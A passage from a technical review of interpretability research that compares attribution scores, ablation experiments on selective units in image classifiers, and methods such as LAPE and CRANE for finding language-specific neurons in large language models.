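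The score can also overstate a unit's effect. If one unit adds 10 to the preference and another subtracts 10, the probability is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.25. The first unit then scores 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, although removing it can lower the probability by at most 0.5.

Using logits avoids this problem. The difference between the logits of "apple" and "pear" is 10, and each of the two apple units correctly gets a score of 5. But parts of the network before the output can also saturate, and changing the measure doesn't help there.

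Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the replacement value *r* to the actual activity:

score = (*u* − *r*) × average of ∂*z*/∂*u* as the activity moves from *r* to *u*

If only one unit moves, this equals the effect of the ablation exactly, because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change. But computing it separately for each unit would be as slow as ablation, so researchers move many units together and score them all with the same few passes. When both apple units go from 0 to 5 together, each gets a score of 0.25, and the two scores add up to the full fall of 0.5. In this example, the method finds a pair of copies that single ablations would nearly miss.

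In practice, researchers sample the gradient at a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points, the last at the actual activity, each apple unit scores 0.19 instead of 0.25, because the samples poorly capture the start of the path, where most of the change happens. More points give a better estimate but need more passes.

### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass. It runs the network normally, then computes the gradient as if the curved steps were straight lines through zero. RelP, the version that Arora and colleagues used, does this for SiLU(*x*) = *x* · σ(*x*) by holding σ(*x*) at its current value and letting only *x* vary. It also fixes the attention weights between tokens and the number that normalization divides the residual stream by. A unit's score is its activity multiplied by this modified gradient.

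SiLU has a minimum near *x* = −1.28, where its value is −0.28 and its true gradient is zero. Activation times gradient therefore gives *x* a score of 0, even though setting *x* to zero would change the output from −0.28 to 0. With σ(*x*) held fixed, the score is −0.28, which is exactly SiLU's value at *x* minus its value at zero.

RelP also corrects for multiplication. If a neuron's activation is the product *ab*, activation times gradient gives *a* and *b* a score of *ab* each, which counts the product twice, so RelP halves both scores. With these rules, the total score stays the same from layer to layer.

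The method holds fixed which tokens a later attention block reads, so it would give a score of zero to a neuron that matters only because it changes which tokens are read.

Arora and colleagues tested the scores by making real ablations in the unmodified model. They used pairs such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The parent", which takes "is", and measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. They scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs, kept those with the highest scores, set the rest to their averages, and tested 40 new pairs:

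faithfulness = [*m*(chosen set) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)]

Here *m* is the average logit difference with only the neurons in brackets left intact. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula as faithfulness but replaces the chosen set with the neurons outside it. An ideal set has a faithfulness of 1, which means it is sufficient, and a completeness of 0, which means removing it does as much damage as removing everything. About 200 neurons chosen by relevance propagation came close to both values. Relevance propagation did better than integrated gradients with ten backward passes in almost all comparisons.

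### From Dallas to Austin

The same researchers then looked for the neurons the model uses to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". They gave 50 such questions to the instruction-tuned version of the model and used the sum of its five highest logits as the output. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold of 0.5% of that sum. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one related to Texas and another related to saying the name of a capital.

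Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their descriptions. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the activity of the sixth group, whose descriptions relate to the word "state", didn't change the answer, even though its neurons had high scores. These tests were fairly lenient, because the researchers multiplied each group's activity by a factor of their choice between −4 and 4. The tests also don't explain the other 234 neurons.

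The single-neuron test is more convincing because it covers all 50 questions. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest attribution score in the group for saying a capital. According to its description, it responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activity by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. For most questions, scaling this neuron alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

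This intervention multiplies a neuron's activation by a factor from 0 to 2, which keeps an active neuron between zero and twice its usual value for that question. A silent neuron stays at zero, so the intervention can't give it a role in the answer, as a push in the persona sweep can. The switch is therefore good evidence that the neuron was already helping the model answer with the capital.

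## Does tuning predict ablation damage in image networks?

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether the clearly tuned units of image classifiers are the ones whose removal does the most damage, and found that they mostly aren't. Over the next five years, other researchers changed how they measured damage, removed units and trained the networks, and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Selective units that hardly mattered

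Morcos and colleagues used three kinds of network. A small, fully connected network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network sorted small photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer convolutional network sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The researchers calculated each unit's class selectivity index, then set the unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose.

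They chose to replace feature maps with zero after testing both zero and the maps' averages on increasing numbers of maps in the CIFAR-10 networks. The averages did significantly more harm. In GPT-2-small, however, Li and Janson found zero a poor replacement. One possible reason is that the image networks use ReLU, a function that turns every negative value into zero. Their units are therefore often at zero anyway, whereas there may be no image that puts many maps at their averages at once.

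The researchers compared selectivity with damage using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the digit network it was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to damage. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The results for mutual information were similar.

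Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for features such as edges or textures. This limitation matters most in the early layers. An edge detector that the network needs for all ten classes may respond about equally to all of them. Its class selectivity would then be near zero, but removing it would impair classification of all ten classes.

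### One class out of 365

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that a selective unit should matter for particular classes, which an overall measure can hide. They trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to recognize 365 kinds of scene, then removed units from it. Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Since every class had the same number of test pictures, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

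The researchers therefore gave each unit a second score, the largest drop in accuracy on any single class when that unit was ablated. Ablating a single unit in the convolutional layers they plotted never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. In the last of these layers, however, more than half the units lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when ablated, and the largest drop was 50 points.

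Choosing the worst-hit class after seeing the results can make a chance drop look like real damage. Suppose that removing a unit changes the outcome for 8 of the 200 test pictures in every class, and that each change is equally likely to gain or lose a correct answer. The largest apparent drop among the 365 classes would then be about 4 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 test pictures each, the same rate of change would produce a drop of about 10 points. A 10-point drop is therefore fairly convincing in the scene network but less so in an ImageNet network. As a control, Zhou and colleagues also erased random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer, and this produced smaller single-class drops than removing actual units.

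Zhou and colleagues found that, as in the original study, ablating more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy in AlexNet. On the worst-hit class, however, ablating more selective units did more damage. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, later reported this second correlation as about −0.22. It is negative because Zhou and colleagues recorded a drop in accuracy as a negative number. If damage counts as positive in both studies, the correlation is about +0.22 in AlexNet and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks.

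Zhou and colleagues called this relationship particularly strong, while Barrett and colleagues called it relatively weak and pointed out that many highly selective units were unimportant even for individual classes. "Weak" is the better word for someone choosing units, because a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranking by damage.

Selectivity was much better at predicting which class a unit matters for. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting weights. On three of them, they fitted a classifier that used a unit's selectivity for every class to predict which class ablating the unit would damage most. On the other two, it was right for 38% of units, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among the 365 classes. The units' overlap with labelled visual concepts predicted the class about equally well.

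Removing small groups of units had larger effects. When the researchers repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a class, that accuracy fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made a negligible difference.

In the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020, individual classes also depend on small sets of units. Removing the 20 units most important for ski resorts left the network almost unable to recognize them, but lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers repeated the test for every class, removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy at telling it from the rest to an average of 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered this accuracy by 3.6 points on average.

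Bau and colleagues chose these units by ablation, so the result doesn't show that a selectivity score would have found them. They also found that units important to many classes matched visual concepts better than units important to one class or none. A snow detector that helps with several kinds of scene may be important and easy to name but only modestly selective for any one class.

### Layers that shouldn't share a ranking

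Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed neurons cumulatively instead of testing each one alone, because redundancy can hide the effect of a single removal. They ranked the neurons by a score, removed them one after another from the bottom or the top of the ranking, and tracked the classification error. If the score reflects importance, removing the lowest-ranked neurons first should do less harm than removing neurons in random order, and removing the highest-ranked first should do more.

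They used fully connected networks trained on digits, on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 copies of each. One of their scores was mutual information. Another was their own version of selectivity:

KL selectivity = max over classes *c* of Σ p(*a* | *c*) log₂ [ p(*a* | *c*) / p(*a*) ]

The sum runs over the activity levels *a*, which they reduced to two, active and inactive. The score is high when a neuron's activity on one class is very different from its activity overall. With ten equally common classes, a neuron active on exactly one has a KL selectivity of 3.3 bits and a mutual information of 0.47 bits. A neuron active on exactly five has 1 bit of each, so the two scores rank these neurons in opposite orders.

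When the researchers ranked all the neurons in a digit network together by mutual information, removing the least informative neurons first did more harm than removing random ones, and much more in networks trained with dropout. But when they ranked each layer separately in networks with ReLU, removing neurons with high mutual information or high KL selectivity generally did more harm than removing random ones.

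Six made-up neurons show how both results can be true.

| Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

Within each layer, ablating a more selective neuron does more damage, so Spearman's correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Over all six neurons it is −0.54, because the second layer's neurons are more selective than the first's but ablating them does less damage. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Choosing the three most selective neurons in this network would give the three whose ablation does the least damage.

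Amjad and colleagues found this pattern in their digit networks. Neurons in the second hidden layer carried more information about the class than those in the first, but many were redundant. Neurons in the first hidden layer detected general features that the second layer depended on. In the dropout networks, ablating neurons in the order of the joint ranking removed almost the whole first layer before reaching the second.

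This explains only part of the original result. Morcos and colleagues had already calculated correlations for each layer separately, and the early layers of their CIFAR-10 networks still contributed most of the negative correlation. Those networks used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues report that the positive relationship they found became unclear with batch normalization or with activation functions other than ReLU.

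Inactive neurons also account for some of the positive relationship. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of 250 neurons seemed to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, and removing all the others changed almost nothing. An inactive neuron has no selectivity and removing it does no damage, so including many of them makes any activity score appear to predict damage well. The result is little help in identifying which of the 70 active neurons matter most.

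Because of redundancy in the fourth hidden layer, a set of neurons could be sufficient for classification without being necessary. The researchers had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify, but 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Meyes, Lu and colleagues had likewise found in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) that removing two units from a small digit network often did more damage than the two separate removals added together.

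In their position paper, Leavitt and Morcos take the combined results as evidence that selectivity is mildly beneficial. Amjad and colleagues themselves warn against relying on selectivity alone. If one class is especially easy to recognize, every neuron in a layer may get its highest score from that class. Keeping only the top-ranked neurons could then leave a network that recognizes this class but confuses all the others.

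### Training networks to be less selective

All these experiments remove units from finished networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected that such tests can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network developed on the assumption that those units would be there. They therefore controlled selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

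loss = cross-entropy − α · μ_SI

μ_SI = (1/*L*) Σ over layers [ (1/*U*) Σ over units SI ]

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. SI is a unit's selectivity index, *U* is the number of units in a layer and *L* is the number of layers. Averaging within each layer first keeps the larger, later layers from dominating the average. Training lowers the loss, so a negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The output layer was exempt because its units have to be selective.

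The table gives results for ResNet18, a convolutional network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The researchers trained 20 copies for each value of α.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from α = 0 |

Even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy significantly. A moderate penalty raised accuracy by two points, and the penalty became harmful only when average selectivity fell below about 0.10. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, dividing selectivity by 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and dividing it by 20 lowered accuracy by about two points. A third network, similar to VGG16, lost about one point when its selectivity was divided by ten.

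A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading each selective response over many units. Each unit would then look unselective, but some weighted sum of the units would be as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers. There, the highest selectivity they found stayed about the same, perhaps because those layers are so close to the output.

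The experiment shows that networks can classify well with much less selectivity than they normally learn. It doesn't show whether ordinary networks use their selective units, because a network trained with a penalty on selectivity may solve the task differently. The two-point gain is also hard to attribute to lower selectivity alone, because many constraints on training improve accuracy by discouraging a network from memorizing its examples.

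### The first epoch

It is odd that networks learn selective units if they can do without them. To find out why they do, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Average selectivity jumped during the first epoch in all four of the network's successive blocks of layers. Over the next few epochs, it fell quickly in the three earlier blocks but stayed high in the last one.

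At several points in training, the researchers removed units from one block at a time, starting with the most selective, and compared this with removing units in random order. In the three earlier blocks, removing selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later, though the trend was unclear in one of them. Random removals did about the same damage throughout training.

In those blocks, removing random units still did more damage at every epoch than removing the most selective units. Removing the selective units did more damage only in the last block.

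Ranadive and colleagues then used the selectivity penalty on the three earlier blocks, with α = −20. Applying it from the start of training clearly lowered the network's final accuracy, but accuracy was almost normal when the penalty began at the end of the first epoch or later. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't help. The researchers speculate that the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can pass on crude class signals from earlier ones. In support, they found that early and late layers represent images much more similarly in the first epochs than afterwards.

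The selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network may therefore be left over from the start of training. But the researchers' word for the first epoch, "critical", is a little strong, because the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs when they lifted the penalty after a few. The effect also depends on a very strong penalty, which may disturb early learning in other ways. With α = −1, it made little difference whether the penalty started at the beginning or after five epochs.

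### Why decoding works anyway

Linear probes give large weights to selective units and often predict classes well. It is puzzling that probes seem so informative about how networks work if removing those units does little. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) compared linear probes with ablation in AlexNet, VGG16 and two other convolutional networks.

For a chosen class, such as bookcases, they measured each unit's selectivity and magnitude. Selectivity was the difference between the unit's average activity on that class and on other classes, and magnitude was its average activity on all images. In each layer they sorted the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then split each of these into four by magnitude. For each of the 16 resulting groups, they trained a probe to recognize the class from that group alone. They also set the group to zero and counted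 how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking of all the classes.

Probes did best with units that responded either much more or much less to the chosen class than to others. Ablation did by far the most damage when the units were both selective for the class and highly active. Removing one such group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by almost 300 places in the network's ranking. For the junco, a small bird, removing a group from any layer never caused a drop of more than 60 places. In two of the networks, other groups mattered as well.

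A unit that goes quiet for bookcases is useful to a probe, because its low activity is evidence of a bookcase. Setting the unit to zero when the picture shows a bookcase changes very little, since the unit was already quiet. Removing it might make the network classify other pictures as bookcases, but Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on pictures of the chosen class, so their scores wouldn't include these mistakes.

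They conclude that probes are somewhat useful because the units that carry readable information overlap with the ones the network depends on. They also suggest that earlier correlations were weak because ranking units by selectivity alone mixes active and quiet units.

The importance of magnitude needs some caution, though, because Hayne and colleagues compared groups with equal numbers of units but did not match how much each removal disturbed the network. Zeroing very active units is a larger disturbance, which may by itself explain some of the damage.

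### Removing whole categories and restoring noisy neurons

Newer experiments have tested larger groups of units and other kinds of selectivity. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) studied an AlexNet trained on unlabelled photographs. They identified units that responded significantly more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, then removed all the units for one category at a time throughout the network. After each removal, they measured how accuracy changed on each of 1,000 ImageNet classes.

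The patterns of harm from these removals were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 between pairs of categories. If the removals had simply weakened the network, they would have harmed roughly the same classes. This is good evidence that groups of units chosen by tuning can have distinct functions. However, the groups were large, so the result doesn't show that any particular face unit matters. In one late layer, 36% of the units were selective for one of the four categories.

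Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, found a case where tuning pointed to the wrong units. They studied SARMAE, a transformer that fills in hidden parts of radar images. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes SARMAE's reconstructions worse. The researchers ran the model on a speckled scene and, rather than removing neurons, gave chosen neurons the activity they had on a clean version. They then measured how much of the lost accuracy (correlation with the true scene) this restored.

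| Neurons restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 36 that respond selectively to speckle, in several layers | −2.5% |
| 64 in the first MLP with the highest attribution scores | 44.7% |
| 64 in the first MLP whose activity speckle changes most | 29.1% |
| 64 random neurons in the first MLP (three sets) | 0.2–5.1% |

The speckle-selective neurons mostly tracked the skewed distribution of brightness that speckle produces, and restoring them made the reconstruction slightly worse. The table's first row uses different test scenes from the other rows, and the 36 neurons are mostly in later layers. But in a separate comparison in deeper layers, with equal numbers of neurons, those chosen by attribution recovered 18.8% and those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1%. When the researchers restored the 64 attribution-chosen neurons but kept the speckle-selective ones at their noisy values,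 96.5% of the improvement remained.

Attribution had an advantage in this comparison because it used the gradient of the same score that the researchers later measured, although they measured it on new scenes. The 64 neurons also matter on images without speckle, where setting them to their averages lowered the correlation by 0.042. Doing the same to comparable control sets changed it by less than 0.002.

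Ranking neurons by how much speckle changes their activity (third row of the table) recovered almost two-thirds as much as attribution, using only recordings and no gradients or interventions. So the failure applies to one kind of tuning score, a neuron's preference for speckle over other stimuli, and not to every selector based on activity.

Other researchers have looked for better predictors among the weights. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted damage to both overall accuracy and individual classes. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) qualifies this finding by reporting that removing the top 10% of neurons by weight caused a loss that retraining couldn't repair, but that almost all of this lasting loss came from the top 0.1%. With retraining, the network recovered fully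 from losing the rest of that 10%.

### What the disagreements were about

Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues disagreed partly because they measured ablation damage differently. For the same units in the same AlexNet, the correlation between tuning and damage had opposite signs depending on whether researchers measured overall accuracy or accuracy on the worst-hit class. The digit networks showed that comparing scores across layers also contributed to the dispute.

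Redundancy explains why removing a single unit usually does little damage. But if every unit had the same number of copies, selective and unselective units would look equally unimportant. For redundancy to produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage, selective units would need more copies than the others. Amjad and colleagues found a difference of this kind between layers, but their experiments don't establish whether it exists within a layer.

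These explanations don't account for one disagreement. Amjad and colleagues removed many units cumulatively, kept different parts of the network separate, and measured performance over all classes, and so did Ranadive and colleagues. In Amjad and colleagues' fully connected networks, removing selective units generally did more damage than removing random ones, but in the first three blocks of Ranadive and colleagues' ResNet-50, it did less. The networks differ in design, training and number of classes, and any of these could be responsible.

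One possible explanation is that a unit selective for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes responds little to most images, so removing it disturbs the network less than removing a random unit. Another is that the early and middle layers rely mostly on features that many classes share, which would make class selectivity the wrong kind of tuning to measure there. In support of the second explanation, Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units highly selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

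If quietness explains the gap between selective and random units, the gap should disappear when the removals change the next layer's input by equal amounts. Singh and Krishna used such a control for their restorations. Giving the 64 neurons their clean activity from the right scene recovered 44.4% of the loss, while an equally large change taken from a different scene made the reconstruction worse. If shared features explain the gap, it should remain, and a score for feature selectivity should predict damage where class selectivity doesn't. Leavitt and Morcos propose a specific test of this kind, in which removing units selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to each unit's selectivity.

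## Language neurons chosen from corpus statistics

The experiments on image networks used labelled photographs. With a language model, researchers usually run ordinary text through the network, record every unit on every token, and boil the record down to a few numbers or examples per unit. Such a summary is a corpus statistic. It may be how often a unit is active, which passages activate it most, or how much its activity differs between parts of the corpus, such as French and Vietnamese articles. (A contrast localizer also compares activity between texts, but uses two sets chosen for the comparison.)

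Running text covers far more situations than anyone could design, but researchers can't control what varies in it. French articles differ from Vietnamese ones in vocabulary, grammar, accents and subject matter all at once, so a neuron that is active mostly on French could be responding to any of these. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises the same problem with top-activating passages, which show what a unit's activity correlates with but not what causes it, and which can mislead if the dataset is biased.

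### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning that a neuron can seem to respond to different things in different corpora. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can summarize a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and the paper treated each number as a neuron. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

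Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random mixtures of all 768 numbers produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%). A clear theme in a unit's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the unit has one meaning, or that it is more worth studying than a random mixture.

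Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections. In 62% of the comparisons between two collections, even the strongest sentence in one activated the neuron less than the tenth strongest in the other.

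Some meanings carried over between the novels and Wikipedia. In the novels, for 27.0% of neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activity rose. In one of the Wikipedia collections, this was true of 22.7% of pairs. The trend went the same way in both for 5.9% of pairs, about twice what we would expect if the collections were unrelated.

These "neurons" are entries of a layer's output, and MLP neurons may behave more predictably. Still, current methods for describing units often rely on a few passages. A baseline method in *Circuit Insights* (2025), for example, stores a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and samples 15 of them. If all 1,000 come from one kind of text, sampling more of them won't show what the feature does in other kinds.

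### Counting activity in each language

Languages make a convenient test because texts are easy to label by language. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), the score that most of the later work discussed here builds on or criticizes.

The first step is to find how often a neuron is active in each language *k*:

*p*ₖ = (tokens in language *k* on which the neuron's activity is above 0) / (tokens in language *k*)

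In models whose neurons multiply two factors, Tang and colleagues look only at the first, SiLU(*g* · *x*). The second step divides each *p*ₖ by their total, so that the results add up to 1:

*q*ₖ = *p*ₖ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)

The last step takes the entropy, which measures how evenly the activity is spread:

LAPE = −Σ *q*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

It is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language, and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, if the neuron is active equally often in all *n* languages.

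A hypothetical neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 3% of English tokens and 3% of Vietnamese tokens. These probabilities add up to 0.66, so *q* is 0.909 for French and 0.045 for each of the others. The neuron's LAPE, which is the entropy of *q*, is 0.087 + 0.141 + 0.141, or about 0.37. The table compares it with four other made-up neurons. In this example, a neuron counts as language-specific if its LAPE is below 0.8 and it is active on at least half the tokens of some language. It then belongs to every language in which it is active on at least half the tokens.

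| Neuron | English | French | Vietnamese | LAPE | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly French | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.37 | French |
| Mostly French, but rarely active | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.37 | None |
| English and French | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.79 | English, French |
| Quiet on English | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.91 | None |
| Active in all three | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 | None |

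Dividing by the total discards how often a neuron is active, so entropy alone can't distinguish the second neuron from the first. The method therefore also needs an activity threshold.

The third neuron counts as specific to two languages at once, which Tang and colleagues' procedure allows, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. Its score also depends on which languages are in the corpus. Without the Vietnamese text, its LAPE would be 0.69, the maximum for two languages, and it would not appear language-specific at all.

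The fourth neuron clearly distinguishes English from the other two languages, but it does so by being less active on English. With seven languages, a neuron active on 10% of English tokens and 60% of tokens in the other six would have a LAPE of 1.87, close to the maximum of 1.95, so LAPE would rank it among the neurons whose activity doesn't depend on language.

Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and set the activity threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. These cutoffs are conventions, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tests keeping between 1% and 5% of neurons.

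### The first ablations

Tang and colleagues then set each language's neurons to zero. In LLaMA-2 7B, this raised perplexity mainly on the targeted language and much less on most others. They also had GPT-4 grade the 70B model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The columns below are the languages of the questions.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
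| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

In each of the six languages graded, including Indonesian and Japanese, removing that language's own neurons did the most damage, far more than removing random ones. This is evidence that LAPE finds neurons the model uses. But removing the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much as removing the French ones did, and removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish score slightly more than the Vietnamese score.

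LLaMA-2 often replied in the wrong language, usually English. When Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activity on Indonesian text, the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%.

LAPE assigned English only 836 neurons in the 70B model, compared with about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer neurons devoted to it. Another possibility is that LAPE misses most of the model's English neurons.

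### Language or alphabet?

Without its Chinese neurons, the 70B model answered a question written in simplified Chinese with a jumble of traditional Chinese and English. It still produced some Chinese, so it is unclear whether the neurons handle the language or the script.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this by converting texts into the Latin alphabet and applying LAPE again. If the neurons responded to Hindi as a language, LAPE should select roughly the same ones for Hindi in Latin letters. In Llama-3.2-1B, it selected an almost entirely different set. Across the languages they converted, the two sets typically had less than 30% of their combined neurons in common. LAPE did not select the English neurons for the converted text either. But shuffling the words in each sentence left much of the selection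 unchanged.

So "Hindi neuron" is too broad a label for many of these units, which respond to Hindi in its usual script. The larger models tested could translate the romanized text reasonably well but still had largely separate sets of neurons for the two scripts, so a failure to understand the text doesn't fully explain the separation.

Selecting neurons a second time, on shuffled text, helped separate the ones that mattered from the ones that didn't. When the researchers zeroed the Hindi neurons that LAPE had selected on both normal and shuffled text, perplexity on Hindi rose to 2.79 times its usual value. Zeroing the neurons selected only on normal text raised it to 1.08 times, about the same as zeroing random neurons (1.06 and 0.95 times in the two controls).

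### CRANE

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that a language's neurons should be the ones it needs, whatever their activity. They score neurons by relevance propagation, which estimates each neuron's contribution to the output, and then compute the kurtosis of a neuron's relevance *R* across many texts in one language:

kurtosis = average of (*R* − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here μ is the mean of *R* and σ is its standard deviation. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. CRANE selects neurons whose kurtosis is high for one language and low for the others, which are neurons that matter a lot for a few texts in that language. Like the selectivity index, kurtosis doesn't depend on overall size, so a neuron whose relevance is tiny on every text could also score highly.

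Le and Li set the selected neurons to zero in LLaMA2-7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests in three languages. Each language had its own random control.

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.79% | 34.70% | 37.22% |
| LAPE, English | 45.76% | 33.51% | 37.11% |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.89% | 34.10% | 37.78% |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.53% | 33.80% | 38.33% |
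| CRANE, English | 34.83% | 28.01% | 28.11% |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.66% | 33.14% | 33.44% |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.17% | 28.16% | 22.33% |
| Random, for English | 42.49% | 31.80% | 36.78% |
| Random, for Chinese | 43.75% | 31.65% | 36.00% |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 44.86% | 32.69% | 36.00% |

Removing LAPE's English neurons lowered English accuracy by 0.03 points, while removing random neurons lowered it by 3.30. One likely reason for the difference is that a random set includes some neurons that every language needs, whereas LAPE avoids neurons that are active in every language.

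CRANE's neurons matter more, but they aren't very specific to one language. Ablating the Vietnamese set cut Vietnamese accuracy to 22.33%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and also lowered English accuracy by more than 10 points. Ablating the English set removed about a quarter of the model's accuracy in both English and Vietnamese. For Chinese, ablating the chosen set reduced accuracy less than ablating random neurons did. Le and Li describe the neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive", which fits the Vietnamese set but overstates the selectivity of the other two.

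The reason LAPE did so much worse here than in Tang and colleagues' experiments is less clear. A multiple-choice test may understate the damage, as it did for the weights removed from OLMo-7B. But Le and Li also had a language model grade open-ended answers, and removing LAPE's Chinese neurons raised the Chinese score from 2.37 to 2.67. Tang and colleagues saw a drop from 4.30 to 2.46, in a model ten times the size. On Le and Li's open-ended test, removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons hurt Vietnamese less than removing its English or Chinese neurons did.

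### Neurons that go quiet on English

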